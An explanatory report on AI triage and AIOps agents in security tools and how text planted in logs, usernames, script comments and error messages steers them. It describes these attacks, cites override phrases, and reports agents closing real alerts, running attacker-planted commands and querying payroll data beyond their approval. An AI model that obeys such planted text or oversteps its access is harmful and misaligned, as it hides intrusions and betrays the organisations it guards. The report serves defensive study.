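# AI agents as trusted operators in security tools: the vulnerabilities they introduce

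## What does an AI agent do inside a security tool?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its staff work through alerts, which are automatic notices that something on the network looks wrong. In 2026, many SOCs give part of this work to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools (such as a log search, a threat database or a command to a laptop) and reading the results. Some of these agents are trusted operators, meaning that they hold standing credentials in a security product and that staff or other software accept their verdicts or actions without a separate check. An attacker who can steer such an agent has less need to defeat the security product itself.

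### From a failed login to an isolated laptop

Suppose that at two in the morning somebody tries one common password on four hundred staff accounts at a company and gets into one. Security staff call this a password spray. Every attempt leaves a line in a log. The company's SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from across the company, detects the pattern and raises an alert.

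The alert then waits an average of 55 minutes before an analyst picks it up, with a median of 23 minutes, according to *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026). These figures come from a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs.

The analyst who opens the alert searches the SIEM for other activity on the same account and finds a successful login from an unfamiliar address, followed by a remote session on the account owner's laptop. She then checks the EDR (endpoint detection and response), software on each machine that records activity and can isolate the machine or stop a program. Its records show that the remote session opened a command window, which downloaded a file. She decides that the intrusion is real and isolates the laptop from the rest of the network. Finally, a forensic tool copies memory, event logs and traces of recently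 run programs from the laptop, so that responders can work out what the intruder did and remove anything he left behind. Practitioners call this work digital forensics and incident response (DFIR). In Kohgadai's survey, a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45.

An agent follows much the same steps. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes how Google's Triage and Investigation agent works. By default, the agent starts five minutes after the alert so that late log entries can arrive. It first assesses the alert's own details and stops there if it classifies the alert as low risk. Otherwise, it checks addresses and file fingerprints against Google's threat intelligence, searches the logs for related traffic, and reconstructs which program started which. It then plans further searches based on what it has found. It produces a verdict (true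 or false positive) with a confidence level and a written explanation, in 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most.

What happens to the laptop depends on what the customer has set the agent's verdict to trigger. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* explains how to put the agent inside a playbook, a preset sequence of automated steps. In its example, a "true positive" verdict leads to a step such as isolating the machine or blocking the user. If a customer adopts that example with no approval step, the laptop will be isolated about six minutes after the alert, even if nobody in the SOC has opened the alert.

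### The case for deploying them

The people who sell and run these agents first point to the volume of alerts. Kohgadai reports a median of about 100 alerts a day per organisation. At a median of 45 minutes each, that is roughly 75 hours of work, or nine full shifts with no breaks, though combining two medians gives only a rough estimate. Yet 18% of the SOCs in his survey have fewer than five full-time analysts. The average organisation leaves about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said an alert they ignored later proved to matter.

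Skilled staff are also hard to find. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey of 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They chose lack of skilled staff more often than any other operational challenge, though only 14% did so. Jack Naglieri, chief executive of the vendor Panther, takes the staffing argument furthest. In Computer Weekly's *Panther pounces on push to position agents as primary workers*, he wants agents to run the alert queue as the SOC's "primary workers", while analysts confirm, redirect or escalate. A team could then increase its output by adding software rather than staff.

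The last argument is about the attackers' speed. Kohgadai cites the security company CrowdStrike, which reports that criminal intruders take 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine to others, and that the fastest case on record took 27 seconds. On the defenders' side, Google Cloud claims in *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* that its agent cuts a typical 30-minute manual analysis to 60 seconds. Google says the agent had investigated more than five million alerts by June 2026, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*.

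Nearly all these numbers come from companies with something to sell, but the argument from alert volume holds even if they are greatly exaggerated. Without an agent, a quarter of alerts would realistically go unread. The argument from speed supports fast triage well, but is weaker support for letting the agent act alone. If the agent reaches a verdict at minute six, an analyst who is awake has time to approve an isolation order before minute 29. A 27-second breakout is over before Google's agent, on its default setting, has started.

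### Summarise, recommend, act

Products called "agents" differ greatly in what they are allowed to do with their findings. They can be grouped into three levels of authority.

At the lowest level, the agent summarises information. Microsoft's Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent gathers news of current threats, compares it with the customer's own exposure and writes a briefing for staff. Microsoft lists its permissions as Security Reader and access to Defender for Endpoint (Microsoft's EDR), with optional read access to exposure data. Microsoft's more detailed instructions for the agent also list Security Admin, in effect for onboarding and configuration, among the permissions that the agent's account must have. The list may combine what the agent needs with what the person installing it needs. A customer who follows it exactly will give administrative rights to the account of an agent that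 only writes briefings.

When used alone, Google's triage agent gives the analyst a verdict and suggested next steps, and the analyst decides what to do. Its built-in tools search for, look up and analyse information. By default, it investigates alerts based on dozens of types of logs, including cloud audit logs and logs from firewalls, login services and EDR products from several competing vendors.

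At the top level, the agent takes action. Microsoft documents a Security Alert Triage Agent that began with phishing reports from staff and now, in preview, also handles some cloud and identity alerts, including password sprays. For identity alerts, it receives the permissions Security Copilot (read), Security data basics (read) and Alerts (manage). For phishing, it can also read the content of employees' email. None of these permissions lets it isolate a laptop, but "manage" lets it change an alert's classification and status. The agent leaves the incident open for an analyst when it judges an alert to be real, but closes the alert itself when it judges it to be false. It records its reasons, and an analyst can overrule it later, but only if someone thinks to check. A wrongly closed alert helps an intruder more than almost any other mistake the agent could make.

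In Google's example playbook, by contrast, an alert the agent judges a false positive closes automatically only if the agent's confidence is high, and otherwise goes to an analyst, while one it judges a true positive leads to isolation with no confidence test. Customers can add a confidence test or a manual approval, and Google says it intends analysts to keep control of critical actions. CrowdStrike makes a similar promise for its agent, Charlotte AI, which "takes authorized action" within limits the customer's security team sets beforehand.

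Microsoft's setup instructions also show why these credentials tend to be long-lived. Microsoft recommends giving the agent a dedicated identity with the minimum permissions, but a customer can instead connect it to an existing user account, and the agent then inherits that account's access. Microsoft advises giving such an account a distant expiry date. Its two schemes for temporary access do not work with the account because neither supports long-running background work.

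Estimates of how many SOCs let an agent act without approval range from 7% to 43%, and most come from companies that sell these products. The clearest survey question is in Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), where 14% of respondents said that AI in their SOC can act independently, including some remediation. Another 70% said that it acts with human approval, and 13% said that it only recommends actions. Darktrace, which sells AI that isolates and stops attacks, ran the survey itself and reports a sample of more than 1,500 security leaders in 14 countries. In the survey, 18% of chief information security officers reported independent action, compared with 9% of threat analysts. The analysts are closer to the work, so the executives may be overestimating, as Darktrace also suspects.

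Kohgadai's survey gives the high figure, with 30% letting AI carry out low-risk actions automatically, another 13% extending this to medium-risk ones, and none granting full autonomy. "Low-risk" could mean as little as closing a duplicate alert, and the percentages are based on only about 100 organisations if the question went only to SOCs already running AI. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) gives the low figure, with 7% of AI users calling their deployment fully autonomous. Bromiley works at Prophet Security. Torq, which sells SOC automation, asked how SOCs use AI rather than what they authorise it to do. Its *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026) reports that 37% of SOCs use AI for containment, meaning steps that cut off a suspected threat, and that only 3% of respondents want human approval on everything.

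A reasonable guess is that about one SOC in seven hands remediation over to an agent. More hand over the verdict: in Kohgadai's survey, 57% require a person to review every verdict before an alert closes, which leaves 43% where some verdicts take effect without human review. Many SOCs haven't formally settled the agent's authority. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% without one.

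### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The maker's rules, the analyst's request and the log lines returned by a search all go into that sequence before the model computes its next word. Labels mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give the maker's rules more weight than text from outside. But the labels are themselves tokens in the sequence, and training only makes the model less likely to obey the wrong text. Ordinary software can keep instructions separate from data. For example, a detection rule that counts failed logins treats every username as a string to count, even one that spells out an order. A language model can mistake the same username for an instruction it is supposed to follow.

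Security researchers call the exploitation of this weakness prompt injection. An attacker can type instructions into the system (direct injection) or hide them in material that the model reads while working for someone else (indirect injection). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives an example in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*: an email from an unknown sender contains hidden text, and the assistant that reads the inbox follows it, collects sensitive messages and forwards them to the attacker. Patel (2025) points out in *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* that in a security operations centre (SOC), the hidden text can be in anything staff might ask an agent to summarise, such as a log entry, an email body or a ticket note.

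Injection lets an attacker give the agent instructions. What the attacker gains depends on an older problem called the confused deputy, in which a program is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose a backup program may read every file on a server, and a clerk who may not open the payroll file asks it to copy that file into her own folder. If the program checks only its own permissions, she gets the file. An intruder can misuse a triage agent in the same way. With one stolen password he has no right to close alerts or isolate machines, but the agent may have the right to do both. When the agent sends the request, the security product checks the agent's credentials, finds them valid and carries out the order. Jimmy Astle of the security firm Red Canary warns in SC Media's *Turn agentic AI from a risk to a decisive advantage* that a compromised agent can serve an adversary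 without leaving its authorised scope, and that its activity looks legitimate to monitoring tools.

Practitioners use the term "lethal trifecta" for a dangerous combination in an agent, namely access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The Frontier Model Forum repeats this rule of thumb. One proposed remedy is never to grant an agent all three at once. The rule is about data theft, and it only partly fits a SOC agent. A SOC agent has to read untrusted content because its job is to examine the traces that intruders leave. An attacker who only wants the agent to close an alert also doesn't need it to communicate externally.

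AI agents in security tools combine four conditions that seldom occur together elsewhere. Attackers write part of the agent's input, since their own activity produces the evidence. The agent's permissions are broad, and Patel observes that the catch-all roles granted in early trials are rarely reviewed. At a financial firm he does not name, an agent working on a phishing case queried HR and payroll data that nobody had approved for it. People also tend to believe the output. Crowley worries about "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge", and about two-thirds of Bromiley's respondents said that AI guidance had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. Finally, the agent acts fast, so where the playbook has no approval step, a mistaken isolation order can take effect before an analyst has opened the alert.

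## Can an attacker change the agent's verdict through the logs?

Anyone who can reach a company's website can write text into its logs. When a browser requests a page, it sends the web address and a short text called the user agent, which names the browser and operating system. The web server copies both into its log. Nothing checks that the user agent is true, and anyone with a free command-line tool can replace it with any text. Login services record whatever username someone tries, even if no such account exists, and name servers record the domains that machines look up (DNS queries). The intruder who sprayed one password across four hundred accounts filled in four hundred username fields in the log before he gained access to any account.

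*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) adds the body of a web request and the raw copy of the message to this list. The paper's attacker has no password, no foothold in the network and no way to alter a log after the SIEM has collected it. He knows only that a language model will later read the logs. He can use one web request both to attack the company's database and, a few words later in the same field, to tell the model that the request is harmless. A search that finds the log line because of the attack also returns the note to the model.

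*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) traces the rest of the route to the model in a prototype built on Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. Wazuh splits the incoming log line into fields and, if a detection rule matches, raises an alert that still contains the original line. A script copies that line and a few other fields into a prompt template, which tells the model to act as a SOC analyst and return a decision. Unless somebody adds a filter, the attacker's words pass through every stage unchanged, as they should for the SIEM's purposes, because they are evidence.

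Gazani and colleagues also describe a slower route through threat intelligence feeds, the shared lists of known bad addresses and files. An attacker can submit an address to a public feed and plant text in its description. When an alert later mentions that address, the SIEM looks it up and the description enters the prompt as background information.

### Summaries that name the wrong machine

Tom Neaves, a consultant at the managed security provider LevelBlue, tested whether instructions planted in logs could alter a model's summaries. In LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, he gave a model a short description of its role as a SOC assistant and a single line from a web server's log. After an ordinary browser name, the user-agent field contained a phrase announcing a new instruction, an order to replace the source address with a different one in the summary, and an order not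 to mention the change. The summary gave the false address. Nearly the same text also worked in the web address. A shorter version worked on a second model when he put it in the username field of a failed login over SSH, the usual way to log in to a Linux server remotely.

His third test, which LevelBlue published in January 2026, used a failed Windows logon. Neaves had read that Windows usernames stop at 20 characters, but when he tried longer ones, Windows recorded 120 characters in the username field and another 120 in the domain field. He put the order in the username field and the demand for silence in the domain field. The logon attempt came from a workstation called LEET, but the summary listed the source as one called PAYROLL, at a false address, and recommended that staff review that address for signs of compromise. An analyst who did so would examine a healthy machine while the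 intruder worked elsewhere. Neaves reported the long fields to Microsoft, which decided that they didn't need an immediate fix.

The security firm Sygnia added comments to a command in PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows, according to Nakajima's (2026) slides for the Black Hat Asia conference. The command downloaded Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords that most analysts would recognise by name. A computer skips comments when it runs a script, but a model reads them. In the comments, Sygnia described the situation as a security exercise and instructed the model to write a summary that ignored the obvious signs of Mimikatz. Sygnia reported that this let it manipulate the AI summaries shown to SOC staff.

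Demonstrations like these prove that the attack is possible but give little evidence of how often it works. Neaves prints one answer per test, doesn't name the models, and used a prompt with no warning about untrusted text. The original log also remains intact in all of them, so an analyst who opens it will see the true address next to a strange sentence written for the model. The attack therefore depends on the analyst not opening the log. An attacker can reasonably expect this, because SOCs buy summaries so that staff can read fewer logs.

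### Four kinds of planted text, measured

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often planted text changes the verdict, which the demonstrations did not. For each test condition, they generated 200 log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as database injection, password stuffing and data smuggled out through DNS queries. They planted text in one randomly chosen attacker-controlled field of each attack entry and left the 80 harmless entries unchanged. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then read the logs as the analyst.

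The experiment used four kinds of text. The first was a direct command to ignore earlier instructions. The second was written as if from an authority, such as a SOC administrator who had already approved the entry. The third imitated the structure around the log, with a forged end-of-data marker followed by a forged final verdict. The fourth presented an instruction as encoded data, but the words after the prefix were plain English, so the experiment did not test text that was actually encoded.

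The model either labelled each log, summarised it, or recommended a response. Pandey and Bhujang counted a label as corrupted if the model called an attack benign. They counted a recommendation as corrupted if the model advised no action or discouraged escalation, and a summary as corrupted if the model accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack, or concluded that the activity was harmless when the log contradicted this.

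Finally, they tested four protection settings. The "naive" setting pasted the fields into the prompt after a bare description of the model's role. The "structured" setting wrapped each field in tags and warned the model that field values were untrusted data. The "sanitised" setting added a filter that blanked out suspicious phrases. The "constrained" setting kept the tags and the warning but replaced the filter with a fixed answer format, such as one of three labels. Four texts, three tasks and four settings make 48 conditions.

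Direct overrides never got a malicious log labelled benign, in any setting. They did somewhat better on the other tasks, with a high of 15% on summaries in the sanitised setting. The fake encoding failed in all 12 of its conditions. The other two kinds of text did nearly all the damage, as these success rates show:

| Task | Planted text | Naive | Structured | Sanitised | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
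| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

With 120 malicious logs per condition, Pandey and Bhujang estimate a margin of error of roughly seven to nine percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise, but the 68% is not. In a SOC where the agent closes alerts it judges false, as Microsoft's triage agent does, this kind of wrong label would remove the alert from the queue.

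The 96% is harder to interpret. Pandey and Bhujang counted no explicit benign labels in those summaries. The model left the attack out, described it in softer words, or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitor that searched the output for false "benign" labels would have missed almost all of them. But the one example they print fits this count badly. The log held a plain database attack, and the summary called it routine traffic that "has been classified as benign", which looks very much like a label. They may have separated omissions from false labels in an odd way, but the summary misleads its reader in either case.

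Planted text can influence a summary in more ways than it can influence a label, which only requires the model to recognise an attack. To write a summary, the model also has to decide which facts matter, which to leave out and how certain to sound, and a forged ending can skew each of those decisions.

### How far to trust those rates

The false claims of authority caused the 68%. The experiment has no condition in which the malicious logs carry no planted text, which would normally be a serious gap because gpt-4o-mini might simply miss many attacks. The failed fake encoding happens to fill most of that gap. With that text in the logs, the model labelled none of the 120 attacks benign and produced no corrupted summaries, so it could recognise these attacks when the planted text had no effect.

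The model's age is a bigger problem. OpenAI released gpt-4o-mini in July 2024 as a small, cheap model, and Pandey and Bhujang's own paper shows that results of this kind transfer poorly from one generation of models to the next. They also built a simulated analyst, a program without a language model that made decisions at rates drawn from earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would get 92% of malicious logs labelled benign under the naive prompt, but the actual figure for gpt-4o-mini was 0%. The 68% may likewise not hold for a model from 2026.

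The averages, however, understate how often an attacker could succeed. Pandey and Bhujang report that mean success falls from 26.6% in the naive setting to 11.8% in the constrained one. Two kinds of text that hardly ever worked make up half the weight of each average, and an attacker has no reason to keep using them. If he picks the most effective kind for each task, his average success across the three tasks is 68% (naive), 43% (structured), 26% (sanitised) and 30% (constrained). Even if he doesn't know which task the model is doing, he can claim false authority every time and succeed in about 26% of cases in the constrained setting, more than double the published average.

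*AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attack testing, argues more generally that robustness is a worst-case property, so a test that omits one technique can make a system look safer than it is. Fixed test texts also become less informative as developers train models to resist them, because a model that refuses the old phrases may still accept new ones.

### Ten log lines or a hundred

A model can follow planted text only if the text reaches it. Many SOC assistants store logs in a searchable database and pass the model only the excerpts that best match the analyst's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested how this step affects an attack. The planted text was in the user-agent field and was meant to make the summary tell staff to report the incident to the attacker's email address.

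The project ran five small open models through nine conditions, for a total of 2,250 runs, and counted 362 breaches (16.1%). Batches held 10, 50 or 100 logs. The planted line appeared once, several times, or once but worded as a security event, so that it resembled what the analyst had asked for.

| Logs in the batch | One planted line | Repeated line | Disguised line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
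| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (never reached the model) |
| 100 | 0% (never reached the model) | 1.2% | 0% |

The overall breach rate of 16.1% doesn't describe any of these conditions well. Two conditions, a single planted line and a disguised one, each among 10 logs, produced about four-fifths of all breaches. In two others, the search never passed the planted line to the model, so their zero breach rates don't measure the model's resistance. The remaining two zeros are more informative because the planted line reached the model every time and still no summary included the attacker's address. Repeating the line made the attack less effective in small batches, perhaps because the models treated a repeated line as noise.

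Large volumes of logs may not protect a SOC, because an agent investigating one alert reads a short list of lines selected for relevance rather than a hundred unrelated ones. That is closer to the top row of the table. Small companies and quiet nights also produce short lists. The attacker has some control over relevance too, since the search is designed to find lines that record real attacks.

Attacks succeeded in about 26% of runs across all conditions for Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, 13.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.8% for Gemma 2 9B and 2.4% for Phi-3 Mini. Emerging Evaluations Project warns against choosing Phi-3 Mini on this basis alone, because a model may resist planted instructions by being poor at following any instructions. All five models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. The results are still relevant to organisations that run small models on their own machines because they refuse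 to send security logs to an outside provider, but they are a poor guide to large commercial models.

### What newer models fall for

The best evidence on current models comes from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026). Canale simulated a technology company, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure, and staged 26 types of attack among the company's ordinary activity. Conventional detection software raised the alerts, and either Gemini 3.1 flash-lite (a fast, cheap Google model) or Gemini 4 assessed each one. The model received up to 25 of the underlying events, some context about the people and machines involved, and an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data. An alert closed if the model labelled it "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7.

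Both models made serious mistakes even when no attacker had planted text in the logs. Of the 39 attacks that the detection software had caught, flash-lite left 17 with no open alert, and Gemini 4 left 12. Both models did cut false alarms by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to roughly three.

Canale then added fixed strings of the old type, such as commands to ignore instructions or to classify the event as benign, and compared the same cases with and without them. The added text caused Flash-lite to close one extra case and Gemini 4 to close none. Direct overrides also had no success against gpt-4o-mini, which suggests that the crudest form of injection through logs now almost never changes a verdict.

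In his next test, the attacker was a second language model that wrote text for fields an intruder controls, including the path and command line of the intruder's program and the justification given when requesting access. It saw only the verdict, and if the alert stayed open, it adapted the text and tried again. Flash-lite had already closed 19 of 46 such cases without any planted text. Of the remaining 27, the attacker got 22% closed at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 had closed four of 28 without planted text. The attacker got 17% of the other 24 closed at the first attempt, and no more in three further attempts.

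The winning texts were cover stories, not orders: a debugging tool that the engineering team had supposedly authorised for an urgent repair, a command line that looked like a routine health check, a ticket number in a justification. Warning the model to treat fields as data doesn't help here, because a cover story is false data, and the model still has to judge whether it is true. The false claims of authority in Pandey and Bhujang's work combine a lie about who is speaking with an order to mark the entry benign.

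This weakness is only partly specific to language models. Intruders gave their programs innocent names long before SOCs used AI, and a tired analyst may accept a ticket number too. But an analyst who doubts a ticket can look it up, while a model given only the alert and its context can't, unless somebody has connected it to the ticket system. The attacker can also privately test a story on a commercial model that thousands of SOCs may use, which he can't do with their analysts.

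Canale's rates are imprecise because the sample is small. The 17% rate is four of 24 cases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 37%. Real intruders rarely see the verdict, although they can guess it from whether they keep their access, so the first-attempt rates are probably the better guide for most of them. An attacker must also already be running software inside the network to control several of the fields, such as a program's path and command line. An outsider with only a web browser can write to fewer fields.

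Gazani and colleagues planted 20 texts, mostly orders, in Wazuh alerts given to Google's open model Gemma 3 12B. The model checked its own input and output for injection, and two of the 20 texts got through. The test is too small to give a rate, and it doesn't show how many of the texts would have succeeded without the checks.

Pandey and Bhujang, like Canale, used synthetic logs, but a production SIEM may truncate a long field, change its punctuation, or rearrange it into the vendor's own format. Any of these changes could ruin a planted sentence or, less often, help it. John Seymour of Salesforce examined this problem in *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference. He catalogued which attacker-controlled fields survive ingestion into a production SIEM, then tested whether text in each one reaches and steers the agents that read from the SIEM. His abstract lists suppressed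 detections, decoy investigations, agents unable to reach any conclusion, and tool calls directed by the attacker, but gives no numbers.

Closing an alert also doesn't necessarily hide the intrusion. When Canale ran the adaptive attacker against a complete pipeline ending in Gemini 4, the model closed the targeted alert in two of seven attacks. Both attacks stayed visible because each had set off another alert in a system whose logs the attacker couldn't write to. To stay hidden, an attacker needs the agent to misjudge every alert he causes, but he needs only one mistake if he wants the agent to do something for him.

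## Can planted log text make the agent act for the attacker?

The best evidence on this question comes from agents that repair computer systems rather than guard them, work that companies call AIOps (AI for IT operations). When a website starts returning errors, an AIOps agent reads its telemetry, meaning the logs, performance measurements and request traces that systems record about themselves, then looks for the cause and proposes or carries out a repair. Like a SOC agent, it usually starts work because of an alert, and much of what it reads was originally typed by strangers, but it can often run any command on the servers it looks after, unlike the SOC agents described so far.

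In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (first posted in 2025, published at USENIX Security in 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues describe AIOpsDoom, a tool that gets such an agent to propose a repair of the attacker's choosing. They assume an attacker who can only use the website as any visitor could, doesn't know which model the company uses, and can't alter existing logs.

### From a missing page to a harmful repair

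The attacker first scans the site from outside, which often reveals the web server software and its version. He then chooses a change, such as replacing that software with an old release with a known security hole. A language model turns the scan results and the chosen change into a short text with two parts. The first part gives a false cause for the errors the agent will investigate, and the second recommends the attacker's change as the repair. In the paper's example, the false cause is a web server that doesn't support the site's current encryption, and the repair is an upgrade from a software source that the attacker controls.

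The attacker then has to get the text into the telemetry, which is easiest to do by causing errors. Applications tend to log failures in detail so that engineers can debug them, and the detail often includes whatever the visitor typed. AIOpsDoom lists the pages and forms on the site that accept input, then puts the planted text into their fields, cookies and headers. It also requests pages that don't exist. On a social network, for instance, it asks to follow a user whose "name" is the whole planted text, and the application replies that there is no such user and logs the name. The tool also puts a short label next to the text, presenting it as a solution or a hint from a person.

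The requests that plant the false explanation also cause the errors it is meant to explain, and those errors set off the alert that starts the agent. In the main experiments, an alert fired when the site returned more than 100 errors within 60 seconds, and AIOpsDoom's own traffic was enough to reach that threshold.

In the worked example, the agent checked network errors, dropped data and memory use, and found nothing unusual. On its fifth step it read the web server's log, where the attacker had planted an explanation that matched the alert. The agent reported this explanation as the root cause and recommended adding the attacker's software source. It also gave the web server's exact version number, which was not in the planted text and which it had looked up itself. Pasquini and colleagues often saw agents add such details. This makes the attack more dangerous, because an engineer who reviews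 the diagnosis will find accurate internal details that an outsider is unlikely to know.

If somebody applies the repair, the attacker uses ordinary hacking to enter the system through the old security hole or his own software source.

### Why a repair works where a command fails

Pasquini and colleagues also tried conventional injection text. They took the setting that had been easiest for the attacker (the social network, GPT-4o and a simple agent design) and replaced the false cause with ten standard openings from public collections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or a request to play a character with no rules. The harmful change followed each opening as before. They ran each text three times, and none of them worked. In slightly more than half of the runs the agent recognised an attack and suggested countermeasures, and in most of the others it ignored the text. The tailored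 text had succeeded in all 15 runs in the same setting. (The published percentages fit 28 conventional runs, not the 30 that ten texts and three runs should give, but this doesn't change the result.)

A conventional injection tells the agent to abandon its task, and developers train models to resist such orders. The false repair instead gives the agent what it is looking for in the log, an apparent cause and remedy, and accepting them lets it finish its task. Pasquini and colleagues call this method adversarial reward-hacking. In AI research, reward hacking means using a shortcut to score well without doing the job properly, and here the attacker supplies the shortcut.

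That name implies an explanation that the experiment doesn't test. The agent may accept the planted repair because it is the quickest way to finish, or because it can't tell which words in a log line came from the program and which came from a visitor. The tailored text also differs from the conventional text in several ways at once. It has no suspicious opening, it gives a cause that fits the alert, and it names software that the site runs. The comparison shows that the combination works, but not how much each part contributes.

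The planted repair resembles the cover stories in Canale's experiment, but it goes one step further, because the false information includes something to do.

The attacker had another advantage in these trials because Pasquini and colleagues attacked healthy applications. The planted explanation competed with only one true explanation, that somebody was sending the site nonsense requests. This is realistic, since an attacker can usually wait until nothing is broken. The agents were also mediocre at diagnosis. In separate tests on real faults with no attacker, the more elaborate of the two agent designs, running on GPT-4.1, succeeded in 18 of 36 runs. The same combination adopted the attacker's repair in 37 of 45 runs. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but an agent that often can't find the real cause is probably easier to mislead with a planted one.

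### How often AIOpsDoom succeeded

The main experiment used three demonstration applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site) and two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, while Flash also supervises the workflow and uses lessons from past failures. Each design ran on GPT-4o and on GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to add his own software source, downgrade a program to a vulnerable version, or weaken a security setting. Pasquini and colleagues ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the attack succeeded in 162 of the 180 trials (90%).

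In the extended version of the paper, posted in 2025, Pasquini and colleagues list the result for every combination. Added up by application and model, the successes are:

| Application | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 97% |
| Online shop | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 92% |
| Hotel booking | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 82% |
| All three | 86 of 90 | 76 of 90 | 90% |

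The conference version gives two different failure counts for the hotel site. Its 82% success rate means 11 of 60 trials failed, but its breakdown of why the attacks failed counts 13. The full results confirm 11, so the 13 is probably the mistake. With 13 failures the overall success rate would be 89%, a difference that hardly matters, but the breakdown is based on that total, so it is only approximate.

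The hotel site was harder to attack because an outsider's text appears there only in traces of web addresses. Encoding replaces the spaces and much of the punctuation with codes, and the agents more often ignored the garbled result. On the online shop, only 5.5% of the tool's requests left planted text in the telemetry, compared with about 75% on the social network. The attack still succeeded there 92% of the time, so the attacker evidently doesn't need to fill the logs, as long as the agent reads one planted entry. Most of the failures seem to have occurred because the agent never read one.

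The table gives only limited support to Pasquini and colleagues' conclusion that smarter models are safer, which they base on GPT-4.1 resisting more often than GPT-4o. GPT-4o fell for ten more attacks than GPT-4.1, and seven of those ten were on the hotel site. On the other two applications combined, GPT-4o fell for 58 of 60 attacks and GPT-4.1 for 55, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 seems to have been better at ignoring garbled text, but there is little sign that it was better at rejecting well-written false text.

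The choice of repair mattered less. Downgrading a program worked in 93% of trials and the other two repairs each worked in 88%, perhaps because engineers fix many faults by reverting to an earlier version. Success rates for the two agent designs were within two percentage points of each other.

Pasquini and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the agent recommended the attacker's repair. A second model, o4-mini, compared the agent's final recommendation with the change the attacker wanted, and the researchers found no errors when they checked 20 of its judgements by hand. A later paper, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), summarises the result as agents being steered "into compromising their own clusters", which is stronger than what the trials measured. There is little difference between recommending a repair and making it if a second agent applies repairs automatically,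 but if an engineer has to approve them, the danger depends on how often the engineer would agree, which the study didn't test.

The models are also old (the GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and the GPT-4.1 version from April 2025), so the 90% figure is a poor estimate for a model that a company would choose in late 2026. The attack method may stay relevant for longer than that figure. Filters from Microsoft and Meta that look for injected instructions flagged none of the planted text, but the team that ran the experiment built a defence that stopped every attack in their tests by replacing visitors' text with neutral labels.

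### Eight models with a command line

The most useful test of more recent models is *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), a set of 32 attack texts and ten harmless ones for agents that debug cloud systems. Shah stored the texts in real Amazon cloud resources, including application logs, error reports and the output of automated software builds. A typical attack text is an error message that cites a numbered company procedure and gives a "resolution" that would grant an application far more permissions than it needs.

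Shah told each of eight models that it was a cloud debugging assistant that could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The test software intercepted the commands before they took effect and ended each run at the first dangerous one. Each model had five runs per attack text, 160 in total, on 9 and 10 April 2026. Shah counted how often the model's first dangerous command exactly copied the planted one, and how often the model issued any dangerous command. Another 50 runs per model, using harmless texts, provided a baseline.

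| Model | Exact planted command | Any dangerous command, attack texts | Any dangerous command, harmless texts | Noticed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% |
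| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% |

Six of the texts were meant to make the agent run code chosen by the attacker, in most cases by downloading it. Compliance varied widely by model. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each complied in 29 of 30 runs, GPT-4o in 22, and the two Claude models in none.

As with AIOpsDoom, planted text worked better when it looked like an ordinary repair than when it was an obvious order. GPT-4o followed a text that cited a fictitious company procedure in all five runs, but followed one that announced a system override in none of five. Devstral 2's stated reason for running one planted command was that "the resolution is documented in the logs."

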